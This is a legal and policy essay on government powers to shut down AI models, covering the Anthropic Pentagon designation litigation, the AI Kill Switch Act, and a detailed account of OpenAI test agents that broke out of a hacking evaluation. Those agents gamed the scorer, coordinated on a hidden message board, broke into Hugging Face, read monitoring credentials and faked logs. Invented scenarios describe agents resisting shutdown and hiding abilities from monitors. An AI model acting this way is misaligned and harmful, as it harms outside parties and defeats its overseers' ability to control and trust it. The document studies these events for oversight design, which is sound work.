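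Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage them. He doesn't have to hear from the supplier, but he must consult officials, find in writing that nothing less intrusive would work, and explain this to Congress. Under section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing, the supplier normally gets notice and thirty days to respond before an exclusion, but the department may act first if an urgent national security interest requires it. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two suits on March 9. In its brief to that court, Anthropic (2026) said it received the notice on March 4 but the determination behind it only on March 19, after it had sued.

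### What the California court decided

Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She applied the *Mathews* test to the due process claim. The government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, which together counted as a loss of liberty.

The risk of error was serious because the designation rested on a four-page memo whose main claim was wrong. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote in the memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it can't reach a model once it is running on the department's systems, and that the department tests each new model before using it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and dropped the claim. One exchange of letters before the designation would probably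 have cleared this up.

Lin found no urgency that justified skipping the exchange. The remaining worry was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future model, but the department decides when to install new models. Hegseth had also planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. Secrecy did not justify skipping the exchange either. The government pointed out that section 3252 lets it limit disclosure, but it filed its entire record on the court's public docket.

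According to Lin, an agency that can't show a particular need for speed must warn the organization, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply at least in writing. She took this rule from D.C. Circuit decisions, some about groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist and one, from August 2026, about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company.

Lin also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids. Michael complained in his memo that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after the designation, he told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

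### What the Washington court decided

The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges acknowledged that what counts as urgent enough for the law's "truncated statutory procedures" is a novel and difficult question.

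On September 25 the court upheld the designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarizes the majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas. He rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company contest them. He rejected the First Amendment claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. He also took seriously the danger that Anthropic could train restrictions into Claude, so that a defence system that depended on it might "fail to engage". The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model, but the majority was satisfied that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates, according to Herbert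 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Henderson, who had written the *Ralls* opinion twelve years earlier, dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not been thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

Lin seems to have the better argument on due process. *Ralls* required a chance to reply before the decision, while Katsas accepted one afterwards, which is defensible only if the department couldn't wait. His worry about a weapon that doesn't fire is fair. But the department had known about Anthropic's restrictions for months, and it could have refused new versions of Claude while it heard the company's reply.

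For now, the California court's permanent block on the section 3252 designation stands, and contractors must still comply with the one under section 4713 (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured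 the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How far the case applies to a shutdown

The litigation is most useful as an example of officials getting the technology wrong. Michael's office was responsible for assessing AI risks, yet it misunderstood who controls a deployed model. An agency acting within hours on a new model would be at least as likely to make a similar mistake.

If Anthropic can't reach the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, a shutdown order addressed only to Anthropic would leave those copies running. The agency would also need to send orders to the military and to any other customer that runs a private copy.

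The case is weak evidence of how judges would treat a real emergency. The Pentagon never claimed that Claude was about to help kill thousands of people, and it was acting partly as a customer choosing its suppliers. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. A shutdown stops the provider from selling to anyone, so the provider would have more to lose, but a credible threat of mass deaths would outweigh that loss, which the Pentagon's contract dispute could not. Lin accepted that genuine urgency can justify acting first and hearing the other side afterwards. Judges who deferred to officials over a purchasing decision would probably defer at least as much if the officials feared a catastrophe.

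The case also did not test secret evidence, because the record was public. Like the dispute over the Gulf drilling moratorium, it suggests that winning on procedure may not be enough for a provider to get its model back. In the terrorism cases and in *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit found that the agency owed more process but left the designation in force while the agency provided it. Lin set aside the section 3252 designation because it also violated the statute.

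### Ways to test evidence the provider can't see

When an agency withholds evidence, a judge can require a gist, a summary that discloses the allegation but protects the source. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *AF (No 3)* that a terrorism suspect under a control order must be told enough about the allegations to give his representatives effective instructions. An American appeals court ruled similarly in the case of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity in Oregon whose assets the Treasury had frozen. It found that officials should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance see the evidence, but that their failure to do so had not changed the outcome.

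Critics object that the agency writes the gist and can make it too vague to answer. A provider can't check a statement that "foreign military intelligence may misuse the model". To remedy this, the judge can compare the gist with the original and send it back if it leaves out too much. A useful gist about an AI model would identify the dangerous ability, the safeguards that were switched on, the tools the model had, and the number of attempts that succeeded. Engineers could test all of this without knowing who had reported it. Sometimes even a short gist would expose a source. British judges can then make the government choose between disclosing the allegation and abandoning it, but a government that fears mass deaths is unlikely to abandon it. The best compromise is probably a very short order that lapses unless officials find evidence they can share.

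Britain also uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded party. They took part in the UK Supreme Court case *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No. 1)* (2013). Once they have seen the evidence, they generally can't discuss it with the excluded party, so they can't ask for facts that might refute it. A special advocate reading Michael's memo might not have known that Anthropic has no access to deployed models, which any engineer at the company could have explained.

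An independent technical expert would help the advocate, but giving security clearances to some of the provider's engineers would help more. Anthropic already held a Top Secret facility clearance when the Pentagon designated it a risk, so officials could probably have shown classified evidence to at least a few of its staff. But that clearance took eighteen months of vetting, so the government would have to vet people at every frontier company long before an emergency. It would also need another arrangement for small developers.

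Judges can also review secret evidence without the other side seeing it. American law allows this for classified material when a group contests its designation as a terrorist organization. The judge then hears only the government's side of a technical subject, with nobody to point out what is missing. The court can reduce this problem by appointing a neutral expert. For secret test questions, that may be enough, because the expert can confirm that the questions are fair and that the agency scored the answers properly.

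Private reading also lets the judge learn whether the secret material matters at all. In the Bank Mellat case, the justices decided by five votes to four to hold a closed session so that they could consider the trial judge's secret judgment. They found nothing in it that could have affected their reasoning, according to McNair International's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*. The court told appeal judges to hold closed sessions in future only where someone had convincingly shown that justice required it. The case is a reason to be sceptical when an agency says the decisive evidence is too sensitive to share, though it doesn't prove that such claims are usually unfounded.

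In an emergency, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorize surveillance of a suspected foreign agent before a court has approved it, if he reasonably believes that the grounds for a court order exist. He must inform a judge of the special surveillance court at the time, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days. If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use what it collected. An AI statute could likewise require the agency to take its secret evidence to a cleared judge before a short emergency shutdown expires.

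The surveillance court has a poor reputation among civil liberties groups because it normally hears only the government and approves most of its requests. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign, and the judges had not caught them. The court hears one side mainly because telling a target would ruin the surveillance. That reason doesn't apply to a shutdown, since the provider already knows its model is off. Its lawyers can attend the hearing and leave for the classified part, while a special advocate stays. The agency also has to face some consequence if it loses, because a shutdown, unlike surveillance, produces no intelligence for a judge to exclude. Congress could bar the agency from stopping the same model again on the same evidence unless a judge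 agreed first.

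## How much time and evidence a government would have had in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and datasets. For a week afterwards, nobody knew whose agents they were. They belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The harm was real, but private companies ended the attack without any official order. A month earlier, in the Fable dispute, the government had stopped a model over a danger that experts disagreed about.

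The test, called ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off and meant each agent to work alone, without the internet. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later investigated what the agents did. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), perhaps 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. They found one another through an internal store of software packages, used it as a message board, and reached the internet through it.

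The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training reach the internet through the package store | An OpenAI team notices unauthorized access at about this time |
| June 27 | An alarm leads responders to agents probing OpenAI's network during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| July 5 | OpenAI discovers that agents have taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI |
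| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they are |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public, but not whose agents they are |
| July 19 | A new alarm leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI, which doesn't yet see the connection |
| July 20 | The two companies compare their evidence | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
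| August 26 | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their findings | The public |

### The two weeks before the attack

The best chance to prevent the attack came on June 27. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the alarm to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

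An official who knew what the responders knew could have ordered OpenAI to pause that one test. The order would have done little harm because no customer depended on the test. But only OpenAI had the facts, and existing law probably wouldn't have required the company to disclose them in time. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, usually within fifteen days, as Perez explains. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't running a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could have argued that the events of June 27 didn't qualify. Even if they did, a fifteen-day deadline would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. The office also has no power to stop a model.

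An agency might still have made the same mistake as the on-call staff, since agents in a hacking test are expected to hack something and nobody outside OpenAI had yet been harmed. A rule written in advance would have been more reliable. For instance, if an agent leaves its assigned environment, the test could stop automatically until a second team has investigated. OpenAI says it is now developing such triggers and clarifying who may pause an activity.

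### While the agents were inside Hugging Face

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 4:38 a.m. on July 11 (Coordinated Universal Time). By 4:07 that afternoon they were running commands on its servers, and by 12:50 a.m. on July 13 they had downloaded private source code. After the first extraction, an official would have had less than twelve hours to prevent the commands and less than two days to prevent the download.

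Even if Hugging Face had called the government on the first morning, it couldn't have said who was running the agents. The government could have ordered Hugging Face to disconnect its servers, but the company already had every reason to do that. The government could also have issued orders to the outside services that the agents were using as relays, but the agents had several routes, so closing one would probably only have slowed them down. The message board that the agents used to coordinate the attack was inside OpenAI. Perez notes that none of the AI instruments he surveyed covers such a channel between agents.

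An order issued on July 12 might also have seemed more effective than it was. By that morning many agents had reached the end of their runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face's own defences also helped end the intrusion. A judge reviewing the order later would have had trouble telling how much it contributed.

### From disclosure to the first names

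On July 16 Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Ordering every AI company to switch off its agents would have been disproportionate, because the attack was over. A demand for information would have been much more useful. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. When OpenAI made contact again on July 20, about stolen credentials, Hugging Face said it had come across the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation. If Hugging Face already had that address on July 16, an official could have passed it to the large AI companies and perhaps identified OpenAI within a day.

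Those days mattered because agents were still active inside OpenAI. On July 19 they took over parts of its research infrastructure. An alarm went off at 12:03 p.m., and within three hours the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. An agency that had to hear about the problem, understand it and draft an order could hardly have acted faster than OpenAI did. Because an attack can move this quickly, the company has to make the first stop itself, and the law should require it to be ready to do so.

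By July 20, an official could finally have named OpenAI. The company had already stopped the test, but an order would still have been worth issuing because OpenAI did not report shutting down all work with the main model's family until July 23. It stopped training and running that model and its derivatives on July 25, and shut down one more overlooked version on July 29.

The official would have had to specify carefully which models to shut down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it powered about 95% of the agents involved, while the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with its normal safeguards on. An official who had heard only that OpenAI's models had escaped might have taken the public product offline and left the internal model running.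 On July 19 a third model also regained administrator access, using material that earlier agents had left behind. A useful order would therefore have covered the whole model family and any other model that could reach the same systems. OpenAI would have lost some research time, far less than Anthropic lost when its two best products went offline in June.

### What investigators learned by August 26

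By July 20 there was strong evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, but explaining why took five more weeks. On July 29 Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during its main phase joined quickly, even though they recognized in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

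This suggests that the problem wasn't confined to a few faulty copies, which matters for predicting what such agents might do next. But the investigators had agreed with OpenAI not to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what an official who feared a catastrophe would most have wanted to know. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such questions could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. So a hearing within five days could decide whether agents had broken out and which models they ran on, but probably not how dangerous those models would be if they broke out again.

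A judge would also need to know the weaknesses in the evidence. OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to analyse, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments. An emergency order should therefore require the company to copy its logs immediately to a place the agents can't reach.

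### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

The public knows an unusual amount about the Hugging Face case. In Perez's broader study of AI incidents, nobody had stopped the system about four times in five. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nobody did, whether someone could have. Perez settled their disagreements and excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

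Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers carried out 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system accounted for the other 32. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have used an existing means of stopping the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez classified legal authority as missing in 506 and technical capacity as missing in 126.

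For agents the balance was reversed, with 30 technical gaps and 5 legal ones. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study gives little guidance on a case like Hugging Face. OpenAI had the technical means to stop the test on June 27, but it did not understand what it was seeing. On July 19 it stopped the test within hours.

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Perez rechecked 24 mostly difficult incidents on which the models had agreed and changed their answers for five. The split between legal and technical gaps depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who thinks platforms lack the technology to screen such content reliably would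 count many of these cases as technical gaps.

The 80% figure also partly reflects its source. The database is unlikely to include a system that was quietly stopped before it caused any harm, and Perez didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The biggest gap for judging an emergency power is that a database of harms can't show how often officials would stop a safe system by mistake.

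An agency that wants to act in July needs technical controls and thresholds for using them well before then, because it can't create them on the day. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated ways governments could halt AI work. They saw no technological obstacle to data-centre controls, but found that controls built into chips lacked even working prototypes. They also thought that measurable capability thresholds for triggering a halt still needed significant work.

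### An illustration of acting first and hearing first

The following illustration uses invented figures to compare a shutdown before the hearing with one after it. Let:

- p be the chance that the allegation against a model is true;
- r be the chance of a catastrophe on each day the model runs, if the allegation is true;
- L be the loss from that catastrophe;
- c be the cost of each day of a mistaken shutdown;
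- d be the number of days until a decision.

If the official waits, the expected loss is p × r × L × d. If the official acts first, the expected cost of being wrong is (1 − p) × c × d. Acting first is better when

p × r × L × d > (1 − p) × c × d.

The d on both sides cancels, so the condition becomes p > c ÷ (c + r × L). Suppose r is 0.001, L is $1 trillion and c is $50 million. Then r × L is $1 billion a day, and the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%. An official who thought the allegation had a 10% chance of being true should act first.

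A faster hearing still greatly reduces the expected loss. At p = 10%, if the decision takes 90 days, the expected loss is $9 billion from waiting for it or about $4 billion from acting first. If the decision takes five days, those losses fall to $500 million and $225 million. Waiting loses a little over twice as much in both cases, so the speed of the hearing doesn't determine whether the government should act before or after it.

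That result depends on both losses growing steadily with time. A real shutdown also does some damage immediately, because it interrupts customers' work and some customers start moving to a competitor. If this damage costs another $200 million however short the shutdown is, the length of the delay matters. The threshold is about 6.5% if the hearing would take ten days and 20% if it would take one day. For a one-hour telephone call it is about 83%, so the official should nearly always make the call first. But if an attack were already under way and r were 0.1, even an hour's wait would be too long once p passed about 5%.

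### When the possible loss is enormous

The formula becomes much less helpful when L is the death of everyone. Valuing eight billion lives at $10 million each makes L $80 quadrillion. With the other original figures unchanged and the one-off cost left out, the threshold falls to about one in 1.6 million. Nobody can tell whether an allegation has a one-in-a-million or a one-in-100,000 chance of being true. If L has no upper limit, any allegation with a chance above zero would justify a shutdown, and the hearing no longer affects the decision.

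Extinction would be bad enough to justify a very large L, and an official shouldn't pretend that L is small to get a more comfortable answer. But a large L doesn't show that the low threshold is correct, because p and r are guesses. With L at $1 trillion, raising r from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred lowers the threshold from 33% to 0.5%, and no test available today can reliably distinguish those two values. A tiny p also isn't evidence about a particular model. If the argument is only that advanced AI might kill everyone, it applies about equally to every frontier model. That may be a good reason for a law that slows or pauses all of them, but it doesn't explain why an agency should immediately stop one in particular.

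A minimum evidence rule would require proof of a specific fact before any shutdown, however large the possible loss. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard would be far too strict if it applied to the catastrophe itself. At p = 49% and the original figures, an official would have to wait, at an expected loss of $490 million a day, to avoid an expected loss of about $26 million from acting. The standard works better for a trigger written into the statute, such as an agent breaking into a system outside its test. An agency would then have to show only that the break-in had probably happened. OpenAI's agents would have met that trigger by July 20 at the latest, and no one would have had to estimate the chance of extinction.

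A catastrophe might come without any of the warnings such a rule lists. A model could behave well in every test until it was able to resist its operators. The law should therefore allow milder measures on weaker evidence. After a specific and plausible report, an agency could order the company to preserve logs, admit evaluators that day, and keep the model away from powerful tools during the evaluation. It could suspend the whole service only after a listed warning. Some disasters might still happen under this rule, which is a serious drawback if the danger is extinction. But I expect a rule with no minimum standard of evidence would fail sooner, because officials would face far more allegations than they could act on.

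### False alarms and abuse

At the 4.8% threshold, only one shutdown in 21 would be justified by a real danger. The formula allows this because the benefit of the one correct shutdown equals the harm from the other twenty. But it treats each decision separately, while in practice false alarms would make companies slower to comply with later orders and judges less likely to trust the agency. Staff at AI companies might also hesitate to record an alarm if every record could lead to a shutdown, and in July all the early evidence came from such records.

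Retesting can remove many false alarms within hours. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one model in a thousand is dangerous and a test gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. An agency that tests a thousand models will probably flag the dangerous one and about ten harmless ones, so a flagged model has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. That is above the 4.8% threshold, so an agency using the simple formula would stop all eleven. If a second test's errors are independent of the first's, a model that fails both has about a 91% chance of being dangerous. The second tester should use a different method, because two testers with the same weakness can make the same mistake, as Perez's two language models sometimes did.

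The formula is also easy to abuse. An official who wants to punish a company, or a rival who wants the company's product gone, can make almost any shutdown look justified by describing a larger catastrophe, because nobody can disprove the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. Setting the triggers in a statute removes much of this temptation, because the official then has to prove that an event happened, which others can check.

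Companies can abuse the process too, by keeping quiet about early signs or calling them a normal part of testing. A hearing can't correct that if nobody outside the company knows about the signs. For a case like Hugging Face, the most valuable rule would probably require companies to tell the agency within a day when an agent leaves its test environment, with a heavy penalty for hiding it. Counting from June 27, that rule would have given an official about thirteen days before the attack.

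## The AI Kill Switch Act and other American proposals

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill tracker, lists the bill as in committee. It lapses if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

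### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, or a product containing one, and offers the system to outsiders through an API, a hosted service or similar means. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' earnings. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

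If the revenue test applies to each model separately, new models could be exempt. A model released in June earned nothing the year before, so its provider could argue that the bill doesn't cover it until January at the earliest. On that reading, Claude Fable 5 would have been exempt on the day the government stopped it. So would the internal OpenAI model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not offer it to outsiders. It makes more sense to count revenue from all of a company's large systems and apply the bill to each of them. The wording seems to allow this, but Congress should make it explicit, since new and internal models are often the ones evaluators understand least.

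Even on the broader reading, the bill wouldn't cover a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but hasn't yet sold much. It also wouldn't cover a developer that publishes weights but runs no service, though it might cover a cloud company that hosts those weights for customers.

The Secretary could close some of these gaps, because the bill requires him to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after. He would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the national security capabilities at stake and the way developers make their weights available. But he would then be helping to decide who has to obey the orders he issues.

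### Keeping a working off switch

The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the part of Homeland Security that protects computer networks. Within 90 days of enactment, the agency would have to write a rule that requires each company to be able to:

- stop the model from producing answers;
- cut off users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
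- shut the whole system down.

The agency would also have to consider requiring milder measures when there is credible evidence that an incident may happen. A company might slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one capability, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. A backup would help a hospital that can't do without the model. The bill requires the agency only to consider these measures, along with the risk that using them could disrupt critical infrastructure. The agency's voluntary standards for shutting a model down would be due three months after the binding rule, so companies might have to build their shutdown mechanisms before the standards are available.

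A company that broke these rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but a company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day and could defy an order and still make a profit. The Attorney General could also sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

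Under the bill, a company is not penalized for a "technical defect" that it corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a faulty audit log but not for the off switch. If the switch failed during an emergency, the company could argue that it had 30 days to repair it without penalty. Congress could avoid this by requiring regular drills and excluding failed shutdowns from the grace period.

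### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It must have happened outside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment, and outside "other structured testing". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
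- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill's examples of the last kind are systems that disobey instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, change their own safety restrictions, subvert monitoring, or get unauthorized access to their own weights.

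These examples are serious, but the definition they illustrate is far too broad. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, though its user can stop it with one keystroke. Something like this probably happens every day with any widely used model. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but an official looking for a pretext could easily find one. The definition should require that the operators could not reliably stop the system, or at least that it resisted them.

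The bill largely leaves out misuse. Suppose a model gives a user working instructions for a pathogen and nobody has died yet. The model has not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and it has done what its user wanted. The government would have to argue that helping this user was itself an unintended goal, which stretches the bill's wording. The bypass that led to the June order against Anthropic raises the same difficulty. Since the bill doesn't limit export-control law, officials could respond to the next bypass as they did in June, without following any of the bill's procedure.

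Anadolu Agency pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face might not have activated the bill, because the attack began during an evaluation and the bill excludes testing. The government could answer that breaking into another company's servers is no longer red-teaming, which by definition happens in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that its agents were still taking a test. Congress could settle this by making the exclusion end as soon as a system reaches anything outside the test environment.

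### From the order to a court

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto it. No judge has to approve the order, and the company has no right to advance notice or to a prior hearing. The bill does require a hearing before the government imposes a fine. A company could therefore contest a $2 million fine before paying it, but could not contest a shutdown order before losing a product that earns many times that amount every day.

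The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable. It must also preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), tell users and operators about the order where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Officials then check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the operating data. The preservation duty is one of the best parts of the bill because it keeps the evidence for a later hearing and should prevent an official from ordering the company to delete the model.

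The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. He has five days to answer, and if he doesn't, the request fails automatically. The order stays in force in the meantime. The company also has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and doesn't specify whether the order stays in force during the case. The court could probably suspend the order under its general powers, but in April 2026 it refused to grant Anthropic a suspension in the Pentagon case.

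The surface mining law also sets a five-day limit, but an operator whose request is denied can still get a formal hearing. Under the bill, the company would have to ask the official who issued the order to reverse it, and his silence would count as a refusal. An appeals court normally decides from the agency's written record and the lawyers' arguments, so the company's engineers might never testify before anyone impartial. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to show the company his evidence. He must report his determination to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report.

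An order would also have no expiry date and no conditions for returning the system to service. The Clean Air Act and the mining law both require officials to take further action to keep an emergency order in force, whereas under this bill the company has to get the order lifted. A court might uphold the bill as written because a company can ask a court for a quick ruling on the first day. An order that lasted for months without a ruling would be much harder to defend under *Barchi*, which required a prompt decision.

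### An invented order after sabotage

Suppose a company earning $2 billion a year sells an agent that manages customers' servers. On Monday morning an operator tells one copy to shut down. The copy edits a configuration file so that it restarts, and does the same after the operator's next two attempts. At 6 p.m. the Secretary orders the company to suspend the agent everywhere.

The trigger clearly covers this case. The agent interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down, outside any test, and the operator has the logs. The company might reply that a badly written restart script caused all three restarts and that the agent never tried to resist. That argument may not help the company, because "interference" doesn't obviously require intent. The argument would matter more for proportionality, since a faulty script on one customer's server is a weak reason to suspend the agent for every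 customer.

The company has until 6 p.m. on Wednesday to ask for reconsideration. If it uses the full 48 hours to examine the logs, the Secretary has until the following Monday evening, a week after the order, to answer before the request fails. The company could instead go to court on Tuesday. It may not be able to do both, because courts often decline to review an order while an agency is reconsidering it. The bill sets no standard for what the company must prove to get the agent back.

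A week's suspension seems acceptable here because an agent that resists being switched off could do great harm on customers' servers. The outcome would be fairer if the Secretary had to hand over the logs with the order and if an independent engineer reran the shutdown within a day or two. The engineer could find out whether the script or the agent caused the restarts long before an appeals court could rule.

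### An invented order based on a prediction

Suppose two independent teams evaluate another company's new model. In their tests it hides its hacking ability from monitors and tries to copy its weights to an outside server in one run out of five. Both teams conclude that it will probably escape its operators' control within weeks if the company gives it the tools planned for the next release. So far the model has done nothing wrong in ordinary use.

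The Secretary couldn't stop this model under the bill. The concealment and the copying would both be covered incidents in ordinary use, but they don't count because they happened in structured testing. Even strong evidence that a covered incident will happen isn't enough, because the incident must already have occurred. The bill mentions credible risk only in its instructions to the agency on which technical abilities to consider requiring from companies. The Attorney General can sue over a violation that is "about to occur", but having a dangerous model does not violate the bill.

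*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power to slow or stop a system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is much narrower. Even if the model had evaded a monitor once in ordinary use, the order would have to be proportionate to that incident, not to the predicted escape.

Requiring an incident is reasonable because courts can check facts more easily than forecasts. But the rule is dangerous when a system could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. The first sabotage of a shutdown might succeed, and then no one could carry out the order. The bill should therefore let the Secretary act on specific test results if two independent evaluators reproduce them. Since a test can mislead, such an order should be short, perhaps five days unless a judge extends it. In this example,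 the order might only need to delay the new tools while both sides argued about the tests.

### The case for a federal kill switch

Supporters can point out that the government already shuts models down. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's argument that American officials have enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for using it. The bill would be a clear improvement on another letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because it names the responsible official, requires an incident and a proportionate response, preserves the model, and gives the company an express route to court. Lieu argued that the government needs "the clear authority and process" to stop rogue models.

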